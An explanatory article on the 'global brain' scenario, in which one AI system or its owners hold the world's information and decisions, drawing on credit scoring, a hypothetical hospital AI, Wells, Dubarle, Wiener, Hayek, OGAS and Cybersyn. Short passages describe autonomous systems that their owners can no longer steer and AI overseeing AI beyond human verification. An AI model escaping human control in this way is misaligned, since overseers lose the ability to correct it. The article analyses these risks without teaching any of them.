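# The "global brain" scenario: one AI system holding the world's information and decisions

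## What the scenario claims

The global brain scenario is the idea that one artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the small group of people who own it, could come to hold most of the world's information and make most of its important decisions. The term "global brain" originally meant the whole network of people and computers, seen as one thinking system that nobody controls. The version with one system or group of owners at the centre is called the central-system scenario.

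*Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) puts that version in one sentence: power necessarily centralises once AI is the "singular lens" for everything people learn and decide. The sentence runs several things together. People can all read through the same lens and still make up their own minds, and a gate that every decision must pass can have very little information behind it. The scenario is easier to examine as four claims:

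1. One system takes in most of the world's information as it arises.
2. It combines that information better than anyone else can.
3. Decisions in many fields come to pass through it.
4. Nobody outside can inspect or overrule it.

A system that stands between information and action, so that choices in many fields pass through it, is a decision layer.

An AI model is a mathematical construct that turns input data into a prediction or other output. A lender's model might predict whether a borrower will repay, while a chatbot's model predicts text. A prediction has no effect until a person or another program acts on it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which collects the definitions of the standards body ISO, distinguishes the model from the AI system, the complete engineered system that produces forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. An AI agent is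 a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as looking up a record, sending a message and making a booking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act directly on connected systems.

### How the claims come apart

Engineers divided up the work of machines in a similar way well before chatbots. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree in the same machine. The first three match the scenario's claims about intake, combination and decisions. The list doesn't cover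 the claim that nobody can overrule the system, because that claim concerns the people and institutions around the machine.

Google's search index largely fits the scenario's claim about gathering information but hardly fits its claim about making decisions. Google says the index covers hundreds of billions of webpages and takes up well over 100 million gigabytes, and that the programs that collect pages, called crawlers, run constantly. The index also draws on data feeds, such as public transport times, and on millions of library books. For most purposes, it returns a list of results. Someone who searches for a mortgage reads part of the list and then goes to a bank. The order of the results influences what people read and so, to some extent, what they choose, but the index cannot grant or refuse the mortgage. It also lacks a lot of information, because the crawlers visit only publicly accessible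 pages, which don't include a bank's customer accounts.

With a credit score, by contrast, a handful of facts about past payments can determine whether a person gets a loan and at what interest rate. SCHUFA, a private German company, rates how likely people are to pay what they owe. It says its new score is based on twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999 points. The American counterpart, the FICO score, uses five categories of data from a person's credit report. According to *Why It's Important to Ask* (Kaufman, 2017), an article on FICO's consumer site, 90 percent of top US lenders use the FICO score.

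In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered how much a credit score decides. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her her data and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

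The court disagreed, holding that producing a score is already a decision under EU data protection law when the score plays a determining role in whether a loan is granted. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges also noted that SCHUFA's reading would leave OQ with no explanation of the logic behind her score. SCHUFA would not owe her one, because on its own account it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one, because banks generally do not have that information. The ruling depends on how lenders behave. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), it was doubtful whether a score counted as a decision, and the judges relied on the referring court's description of how strongly lenders draw on it. By the same reasoning, a score that loan officers regularly set aside would count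 as advice.

### Information and the right to decide

*Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where the information for a collective decision lies from where the computing happens. In an election, millions of voters hold the information and one commission works out the result. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them and the auctioneer compares the bids. In an idealized market, both the information and the computing are dispersed, because buyers and sellers hold the information and prices emerge from their trades. Armies and bureaucracies lie in between, with reports travelling up the ranks and orders down. According to the paper, the information almost always starts out scattered, while the computing can be done in one place or spread across the whole group.

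A central decision-maker in this scenario would need only the information its procedure uses, just as an auctioneer needs the bids but no other information about the bidders. It also would not necessarily have discretion over the outcome. An election commission, for example, handles every ballot but has no right to choose the winner.

That right is a matter of decision rights, the recognized authority to make a given choice, whoever gives the advice. A doctor who prescribes a drug that software suggested is exercising her own decision right. Such a right can stay exactly where it was and lose most of its substance, and the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out how. They call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model a boss and a subordinate face a set of possible projects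 whose payoffs neither of them knows at first. The boss learns the payoffs with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each must spend effort to raise the odds. An informed boss picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. An uninformed boss accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse, and gets α*B* on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well his preferences fit hers. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her effort, is

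*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

The subordinate's real authority is measured by the factor (1 − *E*)*e*, the chance that he is informed and his superior is not. If each of them learns the payoffs half the time, he decides a quarter of the choices. Suppose she takes on so much other work that she learns them only 5 percent of the time, while he learns them 95 percent of the time. He then decides about 90 percent of the choices, even though no rule has changed. Whether this hurts her depends on α. If his preferences are close to hers, she loses little by approving his proposals.

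Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, who have careers and comforts to look after. A bed-planning program or a credit model has neither, but its makers and buyers have aims, and α can equally well describe how closely those aims match those of the person who signs.

Some definitions of centralization combine control over a system with the range of data it draws on. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), an analysis of AI systems under different political regimes, defines centralization by how far executive authorities control or influence a system and by how many data sources feed it. It notes that centralized systems leave fewer institutions able to veto or constrain them. That effect must come mostly from control, since moving a system from ten agencies into one ministry may remove nine vetoes, while connecting another database removes none.

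### Inspecting and overruling

A decision is opaque when the people affected by it, or those responsible for it, cannot find out how it was reached. Sometimes this happens because the mathematics is too complicated for anyone to follow. In OQ's case, the causes were a trade secret and a division of labour that left the bank without the information.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can reverse it or impose a penalty. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, divides it into a "forum's" powers to demand information, discuss the answer and impose a sanction. The forum may be a court, a regulator or an electorate. In Kun's view, there is no accountability without the power to sanction, however much the forum understands. His example is Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that bound the king of England and set up a body of twenty-five barons. Any four of them could bring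 a grievance to the king and claim redress, and if he refused, the twenty-five could enforce the charter by force of arms.

SCHUFA's later history shows that a scoring system can become much less opaque without much change in who has the power. The company introduced its new score on 17 March 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. It cut the number of criteria from 250 to twelve, according to IamExpat's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*, and consumers can now add up their own points. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) nevertheless gathered complaints from people whose rating had dropped from very good to "good" or even "sufficient", although their finances had not changed. One of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Consumers can see in the table of points which criteria count, but they have no say in how these are weighted. Many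 lenders have also yet to switch to the new score. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25 percent of the firms that had used its older industry scores had switched, and the company expected about half of its customers to have done so by the end of 2026.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues in general terms that disclosing which variables matter in a model does not settle whether to adopt the system, how far to use it or which decisions to keep out of it. The provider keeps the power as long as users have no real choice in those matters. Accountability is also possible without transparency, as when a drug regulator withdraws a medicine whose mechanism nobody understands.

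### Owners in charge, or the system itself

In one version of the scenario, the system does what its operators want, and they gain the power. The operators might be a company or a government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI can shift power this way without acting independently, because surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated advice give more power to whoever controls them. In the other version, the system pursues its own goals and its owners can no longer steer it. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider calls the first kind "leashed in" and the second "autonomous".

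The claim that nobody outside can overrule the system means different things depending on who is in control. If the owners are, "outside" covers everyone except them, and a court that wanted to intervene would know whom to summon. If the system is autonomous, the owners are outside too, and fining them might change nothing. Neither version has to go as far as a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that no rival can displace. Concentrated power is also not a catastrophe by definition. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, anyone who predicts a catastrophe should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

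### A hospital network hands over its beds

Correction can fail without anyone intending it. For example, a network of six hospitals might have a manager at each one who assigns beds and decides which patients can wait. The network then buys an AI system that reads admissions, test results, staffing and expected discharges across all six.

For the first year the system only advises. It suggests a bed for each patient, but the final decision is still the manager's, and she has most of the knowledge she needs to make it. Little is lost at this stage. Managers phone the wards less, so they hear less of what never gets recorded, such as which side room has a faulty call button or which patient will panic if anyone moves him again. A short daily call between managers and ward nurses would restore most of that knowledge.

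Then the network makes the suggestion the default. Unless a manager changes it within ten minutes, the placement goes ahead, and an AI agent books the porter and alerts the ward. One manager now covers all six hospitals and has a sixth of the time for each patient, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss. She uses her judgment less, and the log no longer shows whether she used it, because an unchanged placement looks the same whether she considered it or never looked at it. One remedy is to hide the suggestion for one patient in twenty, let her place that patient unaided, and compare the results. This keeps her in practice and gives the hospitals a regular check on both her and the machine.

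Experimental evidence suggests that the agent may deserve more worry than the ranking of beds. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a test in which people ran a control task with different parts of it automated. Automating the choice among options lowered their workload and raised their awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. Automating the execution of the task helped performance most while the automation worked, but made recovery worse when it failed. A hospital ward differs from a control task, but its staff would still need to know how to do jobs such as finding a porter when the software goes down.

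In the third year the finance office, unhappy with delays, starts asking for a written reason whenever a manager overrides the system, and circulates a monthly table of overrides by name. Accepting a suggestion requires no reason. The manager's right to decide is still in her job description, but using it now takes time and loses her some standing. A nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse is hard to put on a form, so overrides based on it are the first to stop. The network loses dissent, and with it the reports that could have shown where the system goes wrong. Restoring dissent requires an equal burden on both choices. Reviewers would demand reasons for a sample of accepted placements as well, and "the ward nurse objected" would be reason enough for an override. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* offers a fitting test: such participation is real if the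 risks that people raise lead to a change of design, a suspension or a withdrawal.

Some years later, the managers who once placed patients by hand have retired, and their successors have only ever used the AI system. The supplier has replaced the model twice, and a second AI system audits the first. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar difficulty inside AI companies, which increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. The hospitals' director still has the authority to switch the system off, but she does not, because nobody on the staff could place the day's patients without it. Nobody in the network can tell a good allocation from a bad one any more, or explain to a family why their mother was sent to a hospital forty miles away.

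Getting that ability back is slow. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires meaningful active work for users at every level of automation, because passive monitoring can slow their response in an emergency and, over time, weaken their knowledge and skills. For the hospitals, this would mean retraining staff and then holding regular days of placement by hand, which would probably go worse than the automated days. They would also need an outside auditor whom the supplier does not pay. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that whoever pays an auditor controls it, citing the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had paid its own auditor millions.

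*Who Can Say No?* also compares such handovers with a power of attorney, in which a person gives control of her affairs to a named person, in writing, within limits and with the right to take it back. It holds that control handed to AI has none of these four features. That is too sweeping for the hospitals, which have a written contract with the supplier and can presumably end it. But no contract covered the moves from advice to default to justified override, which were made by changing settings. A rule at the outset could have named an official to answer for each change and set limits on it. The right to take control back would still have depended on the days of placement by hand.

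## 1936 to 1973: a world encyclopaedia, a governing machine and computer-run economies

Plans to gather the world's knowledge in one organization are older than the electronic computer. On 20 November 1936 the English novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "World Encyclopaedia" in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London. He spent much of the next year promoting the idea in a magazine article, at a documentation congress in Paris and on an American lecture tour. *World Brain* (Wells, 1938) collects these talks and writings.

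Wells complained that people in power made little use of what other people knew. He thought the negotiators at Versailles in 1919 had used only a very small fraction of the political and economic wisdom of the time. When Franklin Roosevelt appealed for expert help in the Depression, he went from one promising adviser to another, because nobody had assembled a body of advice he could trust. Wells wanted an institution that would assemble such advice in advance.

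### Wells's World Brain

For most readers the encyclopaedia would be a row of twenty to forty volumes, at home or in a nearby library, that gave the outlines of every field in plain language and pointed to the original sources. Wells wanted editors to choose the best existing statements, with the approval of leading authorities, and print them as extracts, rather than commission hurried new articles from star contributors. Where the authorities disagreed, the editors would set out the competing arguments.

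A much larger archive would support the volumes, with an index to all recorded knowledge and microfilm photographs of the documents. The British Museum was already filming the 4,000 books it held from before 1550. Wells expected that a student anywhere would soon be able to use a projector in his own study to view an exact copy of any book or document.

Under Wells's plan, a society of supporters would begin by asking authorities in each field to list its leading texts, perhaps ten or twenty thousand in total. A permanent editorial board would then take over, with departmental boards and a staff of editors and summarizers. Universities and research institutes would send in new findings, and specialists could criticize how the encyclopaedia presented their subject. Wells thought the encyclopaedia would be "in effect a world monopoly", because it would have signed up most of the original sources,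 and that it could support itself from the income.

The World Brain meets two of the four claims in the central-system scenario, those about taking in and combining information, but it would have no decision rights. Wells rejected government by scientists, whom he considered too miscellaneous and too absorbed in their own work to rule. But he expected the encyclopaedia to affect decisions by changing what everybody took to be true. He wanted an "intellectual authority sufficient to control and direct our collective life", and he admitted that it would have a bias towards a world community and against national delusions of grandeur. An editor who chooses which account of a border dispute every school will teach has no power to move the border, but over a generation he may affect it more than a foreign minister does.

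Wells saw that people might misuse such an organization. He dreaded an "improvised knowledge dictatorship" and did not want the project to override the autonomy of universities or individual researchers. He warned that publishers, cults and propagandists would try to buy or capture it, and that its own founders might treat it as their property. He offered little protection against the founders beyond the remark that "to recognise that danger is half-way to averting it". A better safeguard was his advice to begin at several separate points and leave the constitution vague, so that later workers could correct a bad start.

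The copies were also meant to protect the archive. Wells wrote amid growing fear of air raids, and microfilm made it cheap to duplicate the whole archive in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa, so that the world's memory would not be vulnerable as a human head or heart is. Copying protects against fire and war, but much less against a bad editor, since every copy would carry the same edits. In Paris, Wells asked for a "centralised and uniform organisation", even though its records could be kept in many places. An old set of films in Iceland might show that a later edition had dropped an awkward document, but only if someone independent of the editors held the films and compared them with that edition. Later theorists of the global brain dropped the central editors and imagined a network that no one controls.

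### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

Twelve years after Wells's lecture, Dominique Dubarle imagined a machine that would also make decisions. Dubarle was a Dominican friar who had trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. He described the machine in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, in a review of *Cybernetics*, a new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener on control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls the idea a dystopia from the birth of computing, though Dubarle introduced it as a fascinating prospect and left open whether it would do good or harm.

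The French text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), starts with machines that existed or seemed within reach. The new calculators could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, a job that took a skilled person at least two days. Gun directors predicted where an aircraft would be. Engineers were studying a device that would compile a bibliography on any question from all the world's libraries, and Dubarle could imagine others that ran a postal cheque office or played chess. All of them collect data, work through a set problem and, if necessary, carry out the solution. Dubarle noted that their results can be decisions as well as knowledge.

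Dubarle then asked whether a machine could do the same for a society. It would gather information, on production and the market for example, and use people's average psychology and the measures available at a given moment to work out how the situation was most likely to develop. Such a state apparatus might cover the whole system of political decisions, either in a world of many states or under a single world government. Nobody could predict human affairs with certainty, but anti-aircraft guns already relied on probabilities, and the chess machine suggested that a device could also find a favourable move. He treated government as a game in the sense of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had analysed how players should act when each one's result depends on what the others do.

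In this game the state would be the shrewdest player in every field and the only one to coordinate all the partial decisions. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. For example, a grain merchant might hold back his stock in the hope of a higher price. The machine would predict this, and the state would sell from its own reserves just before he planned to sell. After two such seasons he would sell when the plan required it, even though nobody had threatened him and he was still legally free to keep his grain.

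Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. One obstacle was the volume of information. Another was that people change how they play when they see the results, which changes the rules during the game. He cited the recent American presidential election, in which the Gallup poll had wrongly forecast Harry Truman's defeat. As far as he could judge, the predictions could stay stable only if most players were unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, perhaps with methods that paralysed public awareness, or if most were willing to defer to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges.

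Under the condition of unawareness, the machine predicts people better if they do not understand what it is doing. Its operators therefore have a reason to hide its workings, which complicated mathematics already makes hard to follow. A lender has a similar reason to keep a scoring formula secret if applicants could otherwise tailor their applications to it.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, translated long passages of Dubarle's review and answered them. The translation in the revised edition of 1954 differs from the French in important ways. It omits economic phenomena from the list of things the machine might manage, leaving only the development of opinion. It changes Dubarle's single government of the planet to a "human government of this planet". It also turns the *mesures* that one can take at a given moment, most naturally the steps open to a government, into quantities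 that one can measure. Readers who know the review only from Wiener will therefore picture the machine as more of a forecaster and less of a world planner than Dubarle described.

Wiener feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He did not fear that the machine would take control by itself, because it was far too crude. Political leaders might also govern without the machines, using techniques just as narrow and indifferent to human possibility. He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where planners applied game theory to their opponents, although no single machine made policy. People's variety had protected them so far, because a machine could not yet take account of the vast range of probability in human affairs and could dominate only a society whose members no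 longer differed from one another.

This is close to what Schneider calls a leashed system, but in the same chapter Wiener also warned about machines that are not leashed. He wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be completely literal-minded, and compared it to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, in which a father wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn, he wrote, need not decide as people would have, or in ways they would accept. In either case, he held, those who hand over a decision remain responsible for it. He extended the warning to armies, corporations and government bureaus, which he called machines of flesh and blood.

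### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Dubarle's machine would have started from information on production and the market. Economists had long argued over whether a central authority could use such information well. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that rational economic calculation was impossible under socialism, where the means of production would have no market prices. A planner choosing between two bridge designs can count the tonnes of steel in one and the tonnes of concrete and hours of labour in the other. To find out which is cheaper, he has to convert these quantities into a common unit, and in a market economy prices do that.

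Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that a system of simultaneous equations could describe a socialist economy in balance, and that solving it would supply the missing prices. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. In 1936 and 1937 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the prices without solving the equations. It could start with arbitrary prices, raise the price of whatever was in short supply, lower the price of whatever was left over, and repeat. If factories ask for 120 tonnes of copper at the current price and the mines deliver 100, the board raises the price until the two figures match. Hayek (1945) recalled in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that Lange was confident enough to promise Mises a statue in the marble halls of the future planning board.

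Hayek's essay shifted the dispute from solving the equations to obtaining the data for them. He conceded that a single mind with all the relevant information about preferences and resources could work out the best use of those resources by logic alone. But he argued that no mind ever has all this information, because it is scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Everyone plans in some sense, he wrote, so the question is whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan for themselves. He thought the answer depended mainly on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people already know.

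The answer depends on the kind of knowledge. Well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge. But practically everyone has some local knowledge, which Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of an idle machine, another of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper makes his living by filling the empty or half-empty holds of tramp steamers. Society can use this knowledge only if the people who have it make the decisions that depend on it, or actively help to make them.

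Local knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change. Goods keep flowing because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver. Planners who look at totals tend to miss this constant adjustment, since the totals are much steadier than the details. Statistics cannot give central planners those details, because officials compile them by lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other respects, and a decision may depend on these differences. For example, a table showing 400 tonnes of cement is little help to a builder if half of it is across a flooded river.

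All this favours leaving decisions to what Hayek called the "man on the spot". But that man knows too little about the rest of the economy to fit his plans to everyone else's, and Hayek's last step is to explain how he can learn enough from prices. Suppose tin becomes scarcer, either because a source of supply has failed or because someone has found a new use for it. Its price rises. A can maker uses less tin because it has become more expensive relative to other materials, and he doesn't need to know why. Demand moves to the substitutes for tin, then to the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know what made it scarce.

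On this account, a price gives buyers the one fact they have to act on and leaves out its causes. Hayek compared producers who follow prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He did not think their adjustments were ever perfect, and he accepted that the system works less well as prices become more rigid.

In principle, people could report much of the knowledge in Hayek's examples. A meter can register an idle machine, and a shipping office can list a half-empty hold. Tacit knowledge is harder to collect because people use it but cannot fully put it into words. An experienced mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail but be unable to describe the sound. Hayek does not use the word "tacit" in the essay, but his case is strongest for this kind of knowledge, since a faster reporting system does not help when people cannot report what they know.

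Hayek's argument is powerful against a planner who wants to solve the equations, because nobody has the numbers to put in them. It has less force against Lange's trial and error, which lets factory managers keep their local knowledge while the board sees only shortages and surpluses. The objection to Lange has to rest on speed and detail. The board would have to notice each shortage and correct the price before circumstances changed again, and it would need a separate price for cement on each side of the river.

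Lange returned to the dispute at the end of his life, after heading the Economic Council of the Polish government and the Polish Cybernetics Society (Kowalik 1966, *La praxéologie économique d'Oskar Lange*). His new essay appeared in 1967, two years after his death. Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* quotes him as saying that if he rewrote his reply to Hayek and Robbins, it would be "So what's the trouble?" An electronic computer, he argued, could solve the equations in less than a second. He now described the market as an old computing device that was slow and prone to fluctuations, and whose price changes made some people richer and others poorer before it reached a solution.

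Lange is more cautious in the rest of his essay. He accepted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, so planners would have to fall back on the market for those. Socialist countries already sold consumer goods through markets, so the computer's forecasts would have to be tested there. He saw a special use for computers in planning long-term investment, because present prices reflect present conditions, which investment changes. For example, there is no demand for television sets until there is a television industry.

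None of this answers Hayek's 1945 argument. Lange had answered the older complaint that there were too many equations to solve, but even a computer that solves them in a second cannot account for a ship's half-empty hold unless somebody enters that information. Since 2023, economists have reopened the question of what a central decision-maker can know, this time considering AI.

### What it costs to compute a plan

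Even with all the facts, planners would still have to compute the plan. In his 2012 essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long this would take. He considered linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for finding the best plan within fixed limits. Planners list the available resources and the ways of turning inputs into outputs. They also give each product a weight, which determines, for example, how many bedsheets they would give up for one more lab coat. The computer then searches for the feasible plan whose output has the highest total weight.

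For the fastest known methods, the best guarantee is that the number of steps grows in proportion to

(*m* + *n*)<sup>3/2</sup> *n*<sup>2</sup> log(1/ε)

Here *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of limits on them, and ε is the error the planners will tolerate. If *m* grows in proportion to *n*, the computing time grows as *n*<sup>3.5</sup>. Doubling *n* makes the calculation take about 11 times as long. Ten times as many quantities take about 3,200 times as long, and a thousand times as many take about 30 billion times as long.

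The economist Alec Nove estimated that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983. A good commercial program of 2012 could solve a problem with that many quantities in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, and a plan that treats coats in both cities as one product leaves out transport. With just a thousand locations, planners would have to choose 12 billion quantities, and the calculation would take about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. Goods that spoil would also need separate entries for different dates.

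Accepting a rougher plan saves little time. Computing time depends on the tolerated error only through its logarithm, so going from one part in a million to one part in a thousand only halves it. Computing the best prices and letting firms do the rest is no easier, as far as anyone knows, than computing the plan itself. The planners could also cut the economy into pieces and solve each separately, but the pieces compete for the same labour. If every computer ignores what the others are doing, Shalizi observes, each becomes very much like a firm, and the resulting mismatches look much like the disorder of a market.

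Fixed costs cause another problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a minimum cost however few passengers it carries, and planners can't schedule half a flight. Linear programming allows such fractional answers, and no general method handles all-or-nothing choices efficiently.

The thousand years is an upper limit for an arbitrary problem, and a real economy may have a structure that makes the problem easier. Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), who have defended computerized planning since 1989, rely on the economy being sparse, meaning that each product directly uses only a few of the others. A full table of which product uses which would have 144 trillion cells for 12 million products. If a typical product uses a hundred others, only 1.2 billion of the cells contain anything, and a computer can skip the rest. Cockshott had earlier worked out a planning algorithm in *Application of Artificial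 Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*.

The calculation can then proceed in rounds. Suppose a country wants 100 tonnes of coal for its homes. Mining a tonne of coal uses up 0.1 tonnes of steel, and making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal. The 100 tonnes of coal therefore require 10 tonnes of steel, which require 5 more tonnes of coal, which require another half tonne of steel. The additions soon become negligible, and the plan settles at about 105.3 tonnes of coal and 10.5 of steel. Each round uses only the filled cells. If the number of products doubles and each still needs about a hundred inputs, a round takes twice as much work, while the general method takes eleven times as much.

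The rounds do reduce the computing needed, but they solve an easier problem than linear programming does. They work out how much a country must produce to deliver a list of goods that somebody has already chosen, while linear programming also finds the best list. Shalizi disagreed that Cockshott had made central planning tractable. Computing is much less of an obstacle for planners who would accept a workable plan than for those who insist on the best one.

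Both kinds of planner still depend on honest data. Cockshott's own paper lists poor or missing data and backward computers among the obstacles in socialist economies. Shalizi adds that people will lie to planners about their resources and capacities, and that mathematics has no good remedy. For example, a factory manager might hide spare capacity to avoid a higher target next year.

### OGAS, the Soviet network

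Viktor Glushkov, who headed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed in 1962 to link the Soviet economy by computer. The project became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "national automated system". His design had a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, connected by telephone lines. Officials could have consulted a factory's records directly instead of waiting for paper reports to pass up through a ministry. Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments, but the leadership did not adopt this idea.

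Soviet experts knew that computing a plan would be a problem. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* cites a Soviet economist's estimate that the world's whole population would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine's plan alone. In Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, the starting point for Shalizi's essay, a rival of Glushkov says that Glushkov's scheme, with fifty million variables and five million constraints, would take about a hundred million years to compute. The real OGAS never got far enough for this limit to matter.

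The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, discussed the project on 1 October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and the leadership settled for a reduced programme without the full national network. During the 1970s ministries and factories installed their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data with one another.

The ministries had good reason to prefer this, because a ministry that controlled the figures on its factories could bargain over budgets and targets, and a network open to Moscow would have weakened its position. Scarce computers and poor telephone lines would have made OGAS hard to build in any case. But the leadership rejected the full network before anyone had tried it, so the episode is better evidence about the politics of sharing information than about whether a computer could have used that information to plan the economy.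 It also suggests that the scenario's first claim, about the intake of information, can fail because organizations want to keep the information they hold.

### Cybersyn in Chile

Chile built a working system much faster and with far less equipment. After Salvador Allende became president in 1970, the state took over many companies and struggled to manage them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. Their project, Cybersyn, used a single mainframe computer in Santiago and a network of telex machines that carried typed messages between the capital and factories around the country.

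The factories would regularly report a few figures, such as output and absences. A program called Cyberstride compared these with earlier figures and looked for changes too large to be chance. If it found one, the factory got the first warning, and officials at the next level would hear of the problem only if the factory failed to solve it within a set time. Beer and his team also designed an operations room with seven chairs and a wall of screens, and had a prototype ready around the end of 1972.

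Mises Wire links the project to Lange's claim about computers, but Cybersyn did not solve equations for the whole economy. Its rule for warnings comes closer to Hayek's advice, because it gave the people who knew the factory the first chance to decide what to do about a problem. However, somebody in Santiago had to set a time limit for them.

The network had its most important test in October 1972, when truck owners opposed to the government went on strike. About 40,000 trucks stopped running, in a long, narrow country that relied on them for food and fuel. The government used the telex machines to find out which roads were open, where supplies were short and which vehicles it could still use. It brought essential goods into Santiago with roughly 200 trucks.

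Telex, the simplest part of Cybersyn, helped the most. It let people in different places exchange local knowledge quickly, and people in Santiago acted on it. The statistical program contributed little, and the operations room was not yet finished. The strike therefore provides little evidence about computer planning, though it does show that a government can coordinate a few urgent tasks from the centre with modest equipment. Deciding where to send 200 trucks is a far smaller problem than setting the output of every factory, and the priorities, food and fuel, were obvious.

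The telex network could not settle the underlying conflict over who should own Chile's trucks and factories. The strike ended in early November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew him, and the new government abandoned Cybersyn before it had worked as a complete system.

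## 1982 to 2012: the global brain as a network that no one controls

Wells's plan had a board of editors at its centre, Glushkov's had a computing centre in Moscow, and Beer's had a control room in Santiago. The writers who took up the idea from the 1980s on left out the centre. They expected intelligence to come from the connections between people and computers, as thought comes from the connections between nerve cells, none of which controls the others.

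People have compared society to a living body since antiquity. The nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer developed the comparison at length but saw one large difference: an animal thinks and feels with one organ, while every member of a society thinks and feels. He found nothing in society that resembled a brain. According to Francis Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Spencer lacked the concept of a global information network.

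The French palaeontologist and Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin supplied something like it with the "noosphere", a worldwide web of thought and communication that he expected to merge individual minds into a "super-consciousness". His essay on its formation first appeared in 1947, according to Vidal (2021), in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*. Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, gave the idea its present name in his 1982 book *The Global Brain*, which recommended meditation as a way towards closer harmony among people. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress later brought in the internet. He noted that a brain has about 10 billion neurons, that the Earth would have almost as many people, and that complex systems tend to reorganize themselves once they have enough parts in close enough contact. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy, because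 it doesn't explain how or why a new level of organization would arise. (Later counts put the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, which spoils the match anyway.)

Heylighen, who worked at the Free University of Brussels, looked for an explanation in the work of the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Turchin described evolution as a series of "metasystem transitions", in which separate systems become parts of a larger system that coordinates them. Single cells became parts of animals this way. Nervous systems went through similar steps. At first each sensor triggered one muscle, and then fixed circuits combined several signals. Later the connections began to change with experience, and eventually animals could combine ideas they had never encountered together. Heylighen thought the computer network of the mid-1990s was at the fixed-circuit stage and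 would soon be able to learn and think.

In 1996 Francis Heylighen and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, which was mainly a mailing list. The group held a workshop in Brussels in July 2001, and the Global Brain Institute has published the abstracts. The Institute was founded in 2012, with Heylighen as director, according to PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019).

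Heylighen set out the shared position in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000), writing that "no person, organization or computer is in control" of the network. The network would do much of what the central-system scenario describes, but without an owner.

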